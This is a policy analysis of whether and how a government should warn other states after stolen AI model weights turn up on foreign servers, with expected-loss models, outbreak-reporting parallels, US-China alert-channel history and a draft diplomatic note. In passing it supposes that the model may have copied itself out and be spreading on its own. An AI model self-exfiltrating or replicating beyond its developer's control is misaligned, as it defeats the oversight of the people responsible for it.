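*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) describes an EU regulation on aviation incidents that combines compulsory and voluntary reporting with non-punitive treatment of the people who report, and requires authorities to remove identifying details. States could copy the non-punitive treatment more easily than the anonymity, because a host government that receives a warning by telephone knows who is calling.

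States may also delay when nobody punishes them for it. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (Kolb and Zhou, 2026) presents a mathematical model of someone who holds a single dated piece of evidence about a changing situation and wants others to think well of its present state. This person releases good news at once but withholds bad news until it is old enough that revealing it no longer lowers anyone's opinion of the present situation. A government might similarly wait until the developer has rebuilt its security, then present the theft as a solved problem.

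The model leaves out foreign help and the risk of exposure, so it gives the official no reason to think waiting is wise. It also suggests that a solved problem is easier to admit than a permanent one. Kolb and Zhou's holder of bad news never releases it when the situation can never improve. Stolen weights are close to this case, because the origin state can't prove that every copy is gone.

### Testing the assumptions

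A state may lose much less from a private warning than the 100 points it would lose from a public announcement. Suppose it loses 30 points by warning privately, and there is a 40% chance that the warning leaks and it loses the other 70 as well. Its expected loss is then 30 + 0.4 × 70 − B, or 58 − B. In the second case this is 38, compared with 96 for silence. Adding 40 points for lateness raises it to 78, so a state that has been silent for a month may still do better to warn privately. In the first case the expected loss is 58 for a private warning and 32 for silence, so the state would still say nothing unless it was almost certain that the warning would not leak. A state that tells one ally but not two other host states also still risks R with those two.

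The value of help, B, changes with time. If B starts at 150 and halves every week, the threshold rises from below zero to about 16% after one week and 51% after three. A penalty of 40 for lateness would raise the last figure to 76%. An official who could have recommended disclosure on the first day regardless of p may therefore have a respectable case for silence three weeks later, mainly because the best time to ask for help has passed. Plans for containing a deadly influenza pandemic face a similar limit, since they depend on recognising human-to-human transmission within about three weeks of the first case, according to Resources. But B can also rise while copies multiply, because the damage that help could prevent may grow faster than the chance of preventing it shrinks.

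A host state that finds the copies itself will probably remove them, so some help may arrive even after exposure. The formula therefore slightly overstates the expected loss from silence. If half of B still arrived in the second case, that loss would fall from 96 to 90, which is still more than the 80 for disclosure.

The rule includes harm to foreigners only if the government counts it in B. The official should count it, but a government that cares only about its own losses will get a lower B and a higher threshold. In the second case, after a month's delay, disclosure leads to a loss of 120 points and silence to a loss of 96. If a warning would also prevent 60 points of damage abroad, the government should disclose as long as it gives foreign losses more than two-fifths of the weight it gives its own, because 0.4 × 60 equals the gap of 24.

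The rule also treats a 60% chance of losing 160 points as equal to a certain loss of 96. A cautious government might accept a certain loss of more than 96 to avoid the gamble. Kaplow and Shavell count this as an advantage of self-reporting, which replaces an uncertain penalty with a certain one. A minister who expects to leave office before anyone finds out would prefer the gamble.

Private motives also matter below the level of ministers. In a survey of field epidemiologists, *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* found that 35.7% thought fear of economic damage had a high impact on outbreak reporting, and 41.1% said the same of fear of media exposure. Some described local governments that stopped reports from reaching higher levels because they feared losing tourists. The survey is small, and the first figure represents only 20 people. Still, it suggests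 that an official may receive estimates of D and B from people who already want a particular answer, such as a developer that fears for its contracts.

Finally, the rule covers one event, while governments deal with each other for decades. *Reporting Infectious Diseases Truthfully to Reduce Public Psychological Panic* (He, 2023) compares a model in which a country decides once whether to report an outbreak with one in which it faces that decision repeatedly, with no final round. The country is more willing to report truthfully in the repeated model. R already includes some of this effect, since it covers doubt about later warnings. But a government that expects several more incidents at its AI companies should probably use a higher R than one that expects this to be the last.

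### Which estimate changes the answer most

Since every number is a guess, the official should check how wrong each one would have to be to reverse the advice. In the second case, disclosure is ahead by only 16 points. The table changes one estimate at a time and holds the others fixed.

| Estimate | Value used | Silence becomes cheaper if it is | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of exposure (p) | 60% | Below 50% | About 17% lower than assumed |
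| Disclosure cost (D) | 100 | Above 140 | 40% higher than assumed |
| Exposure penalty (R) | 60 | Below about 33 | About 44% lower than assumed |
| Damage avoided through help (B) | 20 | Below 4 | 80% lower than assumed |

A fall of ten percentage points in p is enough to reverse the answer, and estimates of p for the hypothetical range from 15% to 80%. When the two costs are close, the official should therefore spend the available time estimating p. Before that, the official should check whether B, the value of foreign help, could exceed D, because disclosure would then be right whatever the other estimates are.

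For the developer's three-country case, the middle estimates were a 40% chance of exposure and a penalty of 100. The expected loss from silence is then 80, and the official should recommend disclosure if B is above 20. With the low estimates, the loss is only 18, and B would have to exceed 82. With the high estimates, the loss is 320, and disclosure is better even without any help. If the developer has to report the theft to the EU's AI Office, the middle estimate of the chance of exposure rises to 70% and the loss to 140, so disclosure is again better without any help. The reporting duty could therefore determine what the official recommends, even though it binds the developer and not the government.

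### How other states' responses change the calculation

So far D and B have been fixed numbers, but both depend on what other governments do after a warning. Laxminarayan and Malani built this into their model of outbreak reporting. A country decides how much to spend on looking for disease and, if it finds an outbreak, whether to report it. If it reports, WHO sends medical assistance while trading partners impose sanctions. The assistance makes a full epidemic less likely, and the sanctions limit its spread abroad. The country reports if:

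sanctions ≤ (chance of an epidemic without assistance − chance with it) × deaths at home

The model measures deaths and lost trade in the same units. The left-hand side corresponds to D and the right-hand side to B, so the country reports when B is at least as large as D. This is the disclosure rule with p set to zero. Assistance encourages reports, sanctions deter them, and fear of exposure has no effect. Laxminarayan and Malani assume that nobody would punish a country already suffering a full epidemic, partly because punishment would be politically unpalatable. That assumption is less convincing for a spreading AI system, which might do most of its damage in the host states and leave the origin state almost unharmed.

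Sanctions can cost a country more than the disease it reports. When Peru reported cholera in 1991, its South American neighbours immediately banned its food products. Laxminarayan and Malani estimate that Peru lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the epidemic cost it in health and productivity.

In the model, trading partners impose heavier sanctions than would be best for everyone, because they ignore what the reporting country loses. WHO then provides less assistance, so the country faces a higher D and a lower B. The harsher response saves lives once a country has reported, but a country that foresees it may not report at all. Like WHO in the model, a host state might offer less help once it had blocked the developer's products, assigning fewer police to the search because it felt safer.

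Promises of better treatment don't easily solve this. After a report, the trading partners and WHO do whatever suits them, so if they interact with the origin state only once, neither can make a credible promise beforehand. An origin state should give little weight to a promise unless the other government has a reason to keep it, such as an agreement it wants to preserve.

Stronger evidence can also make a warning more harmful to the state that gives it. Malani and Laxminarayan's *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (2011), the published version of the model, finds that better detection may fail to increase reporting because a country loses more trade when its report is more reliable. An origin state that has matched the files on foreign servers will be easier to believe than one passing on a rumour, so it may face a stricter ban. Information from outsiders, such as rumours,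 is less likely to discourage disclosure. Independent researchers who search for AI agents could provide such information, and they also raise p.

Preemptive sanctions, which rest on suspicion alone, add to the cost of silence. In 2006, poultry sales in Bulgaria fell by 60% before anyone had found bird flu in the country's swans. In the second case after a month's delay, disclosure costs 120 and silence 96. If suspicion alone cost the silent state more than 60 points, disclosure would again cost less than silence. The state has a 40% chance of bearing that cost without ever being exposed, and 0.4 × 60 is 24, which is the difference between 120 and 96. Resources accordingly recommends more assistance, and perhaps payments to offset the sanctions, but not limits on preemptive ones.

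When South Africa announced Omicron, the benefits of the warning went mainly to other countries. *The End of the Beginning* notes that patients in southern Africa were often the last to receive the updated vaccines, even though the region's researchers had helped provide the genetic information used to develop them. The travel bans harmed South Africa (D), and it received little benefit (B) in return. An origin state whose model threatens mainly other countries could be in the same position, unless those countries offer it something in return.

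How much a state gets back may depend on its ties to the states it warns. *Empowered by Information* (Ge, 2025) argues that countries with close ties to the major Western powers receive more help and face fewer bans, because cutting them off would hurt those powers too. Isolated countries can expect strict bans and little help. With R at 60, a well-connected state might have a D of 60 and a B of 40, giving a threshold of 17%. An isolated state might have a D of 140 and a B of 10, giving a threshold of 65%.

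Ge tested the argument on WHO's published outbreak reports for 151 countries between 1996 and 2019. After governments gave WHO the power to publish information without the affected country's consent, reporting rose among countries that voted less like the United States at the United Nations, relative to countries that voted more like it. Voting differently from China or Russia had no such effect. WHO could have produced some of the increase by publishing more reports itself, but the result held when Ge removed reports that showed no sign of government cooperation.

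This is the best evidence here that a higher p leads governments to disclose information they would otherwise hide. But in Ge's model, the isolated countries that start reporting still face strict bans and get little help, because WHO's new power raises their chance of exposure without making other states more generous. An isolated origin state may therefore disclose only when it expects others to find out, which could be too late for a takedown.

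## Choosing whom to warn and what to tell them

If the comparison favours disclosure, the official has to decide which government to call first and how much to tell it. Both decisions depend a lot on where the copies are. Suppose eight of the 14 known servers are in the larger allied state, five are in the smaller one, and one is in the rival state. The origin state's cloud company owns ten of the 13 servers in the allied states. Local firms own the other three and the one in the rival state.

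### What each recipient can do with a warning

| Recipient | Help it can give | Risk of a leak | How it could misuse the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allied host states | Seize servers, question local firms, search for unknown copies | Moderate, because police, ministries and companies all have to know | Keep a copy of the model for their own specialists |
| Allies without copies | Specialists, intelligence, a go-between with the rival | Low for one ally, high for a large group | Ask for favours in return |
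| A rival host state | Compel firms on its own territory, which nobody else can do | Low by accident, high if publicity suits it | Take the weights, or learn how the developer's security failed |
| An international body | Reach many states at once and keep the source confidential | High if many members receive the warning | Publish it and prompt bans |
| The public | Reach the owners of infected machines and independent researchers | Certain | Give the thief time to move the files |

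The origin state should usually warn host states first, because only they can send police to the servers. The official would start with the ally that has eight of the servers and call the smaller ally within a few hours. If the smaller ally heard the news from the larger one, it would reasonably conclude that the origin state had meant to leave it out.

Warning an ally that hosts no copies is more comfortable than warning a rival that does, but it achieves less. It makes sense mainly when the origin state lacks specialists, or when the rival will take calls from the ally but not from the origin state. Each additional government warned also makes a leak more likely. If each has a 10% chance of leaking within a week, the chance of at least one leak is 19% with two governments and 65% with ten.

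Carnegie and Carson's disclosure dilemma also applies to server addresses, so the official should check where each address came from before sharing it. An address from a payment record is fairly safe to share, but one that an intelligence agency found by watching the rival's networks may not be.

Announcing the event publicly before calling anyone makes sense only when the copies are on machines whose owners no government can reach quickly, such as household television boxes. If the copies are on rented servers, announcing first mostly helps the thief.

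Officials still have no international body to warn, and the two leading AI powers disagree about whether to build one. China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, as its foreign ministry repeated in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Donald Trump opposes global rules that could stifle the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Neither position rules out a modest alert service.

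### The planned line between Washington and Beijing

If the origin state is the United States and the rival is China, or the reverse, the official might hope to use the incident channel the two governments agreed on in September 2026. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed the channel to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and kept chip export controls out of the proposal. The channel was meant for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026).

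Within a week, both governments announced an agreement in nearly identical words, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and another round of talks "by November 2026", while China's State Council wrote "AI incidents" and "in November 2026". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said the two leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text does not use it. The difference is probably harmless, but someone in Washington could one day argue that a small stolen model is not "super intelligence" and does not require an alert.

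Bessent had said that either government should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models, which leaves the warning to the state where the model originated. By 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would count, or what the other side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

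It is unclear whether the November talks took place. The United States and China had held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). On 10 November, Bessent said a dialogue in Shenzhen would cover testing methods and create the alert channel (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

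Trump and Xi Jinping met there on 19 November. In the Chinese account, carried in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI security risks. Neither that account nor AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which covers Bessent's remarks the next day, mentions the channel. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on AI safety that neither of the other accounts confirms. Officials may have met separately without announcing it, or the governments may regard the summit itself as the November round.

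The AI talks are vulnerable because they are tied to trade. The US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips in the same week as the summit, and a government angry about chips could easily suspend the talks. For now, the official has to rely on the older lines.

### Unanswered calls and proposals for a better line

The leaders of the United States and China have had a hotline since 1998, and their militaries have had a telephone link since 2008, but both have a poor record. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh recount in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered after the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and again after a midair collision near Hainan Island in 2001. China also left the military link unused during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the balloon incident of 2023.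 Even when both sides are willing, a call on the military link requires 48 hours' notice. If the AI system's copies double every two days, there will be twice as many by the time the call takes place.

The link has worked at least once. In 2020, American defence officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack, and General Mark Milley reportedly used the link to reassure his counterpart. Ruhl cites this case and notes that most crisis communications are classified, so the known failures may overstate how often the link fails. The public cases are few, but they suggest that China tends to ignore the telephone when it is angry with the United States and to answer when it is worried. An American official would therefore have a better chance of getting through before China found the copies on its own.

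Ruhl's proposal for an AI hotline draws on the Cold War. Before Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the Soviet embassy relied on a messenger to carry its telegrams to Western Union. A 1971 agreement highlighted the hotline's use for nuclear accidents and covered warnings of planned missile launches. Ruhl suggests either a dedicated line for AI incidents or an explicit agreement to discuss them on the existing lines. The arrangement could also require notice of major training runs and new military AI systems. An agreement to use the existing lines would be quicker to reach, but the 48-hour delay on the military link would remain.

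The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, has published two related proposals. In one, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing US–China dialogue to agree on definitions, share information routinely, set notification procedures and review incidents. They model it on the two militaries' regular talks about safety at sea, which they cite as evidence that such meetings can last if the subject stays narrow and both sides benefit. China cancelled those talks in 2022 in protest at Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, so the model is less durable than Godek and Elmgren suggest.

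In their provisional design, Elmgren and Koh try to avoid this problem by keeping the channel away from the military. On the American side, they suggest the State Department, supported by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main point of contact with AI developers. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's lead AI regulator. The channel would be voluntary and limited to technical facts, and staff would exchange routine messages between emergencies to keep it working.

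Routine use is the best part of the design, because it gives technicians in both capitals some experience of each other before a crisis. The definition of an incident is more doubtful. Elmgren and Koh require a danger to life or property that calls for "an urgent large-scale response", and 14 quiet servers may not qualify. But they also list theft by third parties among the channel's subjects, and give stolen weights spreading out of control as an example. They would exclude clearly hostile acts that investigators have attributed to a state. The official in the hypothetical doesn't know who the thief is, so the channel would be useful only if governments could use it before finding out.

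Other origin states have fewer plans to draw on. In November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States and China did not sign. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. If each of the 16 signatories had a 10% chance of leaking an alert, one sent to all of them would have an 81% chance of becoming public, so it would suit a general description of the danger better than a list of servers.

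On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" that would include disclosure of risks and incidents, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Britain will pursue it during its G20 presidency in 2027, so officials cannot use it this year.

The official can warn the two allied governments in the hypothetical through existing channels. Their police and national cyber security centres already receive lists of infected machines from abroad, and the people who read those lists can act on them the same day. The official should also call a senior person so that the request doesn't wait behind ordinary fraud cases.

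### A first warning to the larger ally

The official should telephone first and send a written note within minutes, so nobody has to work from memory. The draft below is in the third person, as diplomatic notes often are.

> Wednesday, 08:00 UTC. Confidential. Copies of an AI model made by a company in the origin state are running without permission on at least 14 servers in three countries (high confidence). Eight of these servers are in the host state. The total is probably between 14 and 30 (low confidence, because the searches covered only rented servers). People are probably making the copies (moderate confidence), but the developer does not know who took the files and cannot rule out that the model copied itself out. Investigators know of no attack by the copies so far. The annex lists the eight addresses, the customer accounts and the digital fingerprints of the model's files. A cloud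 company based in the origin state owns six of the eight servers and will disconnect them at 18:00 UTC today. Two local firms own the others. The origin state asks the host state to name, by 10:00 today, a contact who can answer at any hour; to have the two local firms disconnect their servers at 18:00 today and keep the disks under seal; and to ask other rental firms, by 18:00 on Friday, whether they hold files with the same fingerprints. It also asks that nobody contact the customer before the shutdown, and that nobody run or copy the model at any time without first speaking to the developer. The origin state does not claim that it has found every copy, that the model is harmless, or that any government took it, and it is not accusing the firms that own the servers of wrongdoing. It will send the next update at 20:00 UTC today and then daily at that time, even if nothing has changed, and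 will call at once if a copy attacks anyone or begins to copy itself.

The requests are small enough for the ally to carry out before it has formed a view of the whole incident. Each has its own deadline, because an ally that reads only "as soon as possible" may wait until its internal meetings are over. The shutdown happens at the same hour everywhere so that the thief gets no warning.

The list of things the origin state does not claim is meant to prevent misunderstandings that would be hard to correct later. Without it, an ally might read the warning as assurance that its other data centres are unaffected, or as an accusation against a particular government.

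The draft mentions three countries without naming the other two. If the ally asks, the official can name them by phone, and should also say whether those governments already know. Otherwise a well-meaning ally might call the rival before the server there is gone.

Asking for the disks under seal is risky because each one holds a working copy of the model, and allies want capable models too. But investigators need the disks to find the thief. The developer could offer to send someone to examine them alongside the ally's police, which would also speed up the search. If the official does not trust the ally with the files, the firm can save the login records separately and then wipe the disks, although this may destroy other evidence.

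### What a takedown needs and what reveals the design

| Information | Use in a takedown | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses and accounts | Locating the known copies | Possibly how investigators found them |
| Digital fingerprints of the files | Recognising exact copies | Nothing about how the model works |
| Size of the files and type of chips | Searching for copies that someone has altered | The approximate number of parameters |
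| Answers to selected prompts | Identifying altered copies | Some of the model's behaviour |
| What the model can do | Deciding which hospitals, banks and networks to protect | Its strengths and weaknesses |
| Weights, training methods and source code | None | The design itself |

A host state can carry out most of a takedown with the addresses, accounts and fingerprints, which reveal almost nothing about the model's design. The size of the files is more sensitive because it can reveal how many parameters the model has. If the weights take up 800 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, the model has about 400 billion parameters. The note can instead say "more than 500 gigabytes", which is precise enough for a rental firm to check its largest customers.

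If someone has compressed or retrained a copy, the developer can send prompts to the host state and check the copy's answers on the developer's own premises, so the host state never needs the original model.

If the copying is automatic, the host state also needs a description of how the system spreads. That description could help criminals, so the official may prefer to send it only to the national cyber security centre.

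Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in EconoTimes, suggests that the United States and China could begin with limited technical exchanges that avoid sensitive details. Fingerprints would suit such exchanges well. The two governments could agree on a common fingerprint format now, before either has a stolen model to report.

### When a warning leads a rival to the weights

The single server in the rival state is the hardest to deal with. If the official sends the rival the server's address and asks for the files to be deleted, the rival's officials could order the rental firm to copy the disk before disconnecting the server, then confirm that they had complied. The origin state could not check whether anyone had kept a copy.

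The damage depends on how much the rival would gain. If the weights are already public, it gains nothing. If its intelligence service stole them, it already has them, and a warning mainly reveals that the theft has been discovered. The damage is greatest when the model is closed and well ahead of the rival's own. Even then, the advantage may not last long, because open-weight models have been catching up quickly with closed ones.

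Suppose the origin state would lose 150 points if the rival obtained the weights. The chances below are guesses, like the earlier estimates.

| Approach to the rival | Chance that it obtains the weights | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the server running and say nothing | 40% | 60 |
| Have the rental firm close the account, then call the rival | 50% | 75 |
| Give the rival the address and ask it to delete the files | 80% | 120 |

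Closing the account and then calling is the best of the three approaches in this example once the exposure penalty is included. The table omits that penalty, so it shows the lowest loss for saying nothing. Two allied governments and several companies already know about the event, so there might be a 50% chance that the rival learns it was left out. With R at 60, this adds 30 points to the loss from silence, raising it to 90. If that chance were below 25%, silence would have the lowest loss, but it would leave the copy running, and the copy could restart the others.

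A deletion request works best between governments that expect to need the same favour from each other. It can also succeed when the model is old, or when the host state already has something better. The official could ask for an observer from a third country, but the observer would see only what happened after arriving. The request fails if the host state wants the model and doesn't expect to be caught keeping a copy.

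In a company-to-company takedown, the developer tells the rental firm that a customer is running stolen software and asks it to close the account and erase the disk. The complaint is true, and it doesn't need to mention how valuable the software is. The takedown can be finished within an hour. It fails if the firm keeps backups, has to report such complaints to its government, or ignores emails from strangers. It is also too slow if the system is copying itself to new firms faster than anyone can write to them. The developer should ask for the account's login and payment records before the firm erases the disk.

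Delay means warning the allies now and the rival after the server is gone. Waiting a few hours adds little risk, since copies that double every two days grow by only about 9% in six hours. Waiting a few weeks is much riskier, because the allies may leak the warning and the rival may find the server first. Delay is the wrong choice if the copy threatens people in the rival state, who could be hurt while the official protects the developer's property.

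In the hypothetical, the official could combine a company-to-company takedown with a short delay. The developer sends a complaint to the fourth firm at 17:30, so that the firm can disconnect its server at the same time as the others. At 19:00, whether or not the firm has replied, the official calls the rival, explains what was on the server, and admits that the complaint was part of the operation. The rival would probably work this out anyway, and it is better for them to hear it from the official than to find it in the firm's records.

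The official then has to decide whether to give the rival the fingerprints. The rival could use them to search its territory for other copies, but it could also keep any copy it found. If the model is dangerous mainly because of what a thief could do with it, and there is no sign of a second copy in the rival state, the official might hold the fingerprints back for now. If the system is copying itself, the rival needs them immediately.

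The official should warn the rival first if the copy on the rival's territory is attacking something, or if its behaviour could look like a foreign attack. In the example, giving the rival the address straight away leaves the origin state 45 points worse off than closing the account first. If warning the rival several hours earlier would prevent more than 45 points of damage, the official should call at once and accept that the rival will probably get the weights.

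Once the servers are off and all three governments know, the official can prepare a public statement. If the developer has signed the EU's code and must report by Sunday, the statement should be ready on Saturday, because more people will soon know about the event and one of them may tell a journalist.

### How first warnings go wrong

Officials often wait for certainty because they don't want to call a foreign government about a mistake. Typically, each meeting ends with a request for one more test while the recommendation stays the same. As a rough calculation, suppose a warning does 40 points of good if the copies are real and 10 points of harm, through embarrassment, if they are not. The official should then warn as soon as the chance that they are real exceeds 20%, because at 20% the expected benefit (0.2 × 40) equals the expected harm (0.8 × 10). In the hypothetical, the developer has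 already matched the files on several servers, so further tests could hardly change the decision to warn.

Officials may also be tempted to give a low figure first and correct it later, as Beijing did with its SARS cases. If each estimate were as likely to be too low as too high, three increases in a row would happen only about one time in eight. An official who has raised the number of copies three times should therefore suspect that someone is choosing the lowest defensible figure each time, and ask the investigators for their own range.

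Some warnings will be false alarms. The supposed copies may belong to a customer with a valid licence, or two teams may have relied on the same faulty log without realising it. The official should be suspicious when all the evidence comes from a single source. A warning marked "unconfirmed" does less harm if it proves wrong, provided everyone who received it also receives the correction. Regular messages of the kind Elmgren and Koh recommend should also help, because a mistaken alert is less alarming on a line that carries routine messages than on one that has never been used.

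The most dangerous mistake is to send a warning that the rival sees as cover for an attack. Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as summarised by EconoTimes, that Washington and Beijing lack shared criteria for when to send notice and how to respond, so one of them could misread a technical event as an attack. A warning can make that misreading more likely if it arrives while the rival's security staff are finding foreign intruders in their networks, because it will sound like an excuse.

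The official can reduce this danger by giving the rival something it can check without help, such as the account records of the server that has just gone offline. When giving the warning, the official should not ask for access to the rival's networks or ask the rival to switch off any system it uses to detect attacks. Before the call, the official should find out whether the origin state's intelligence agencies are active on those networks, and ask them to stop anything that might look like part of the same event.

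If the rival replies by asking who authorised the operation, raises its military alert level or cuts off other contacts, it has probably misunderstood the warning. Repeating it more urgently on the same line may only make the warning look more suspicious. The official could instead ask a third government, one the rival trusts, to examine the evidence and tell the rival what it concludes.
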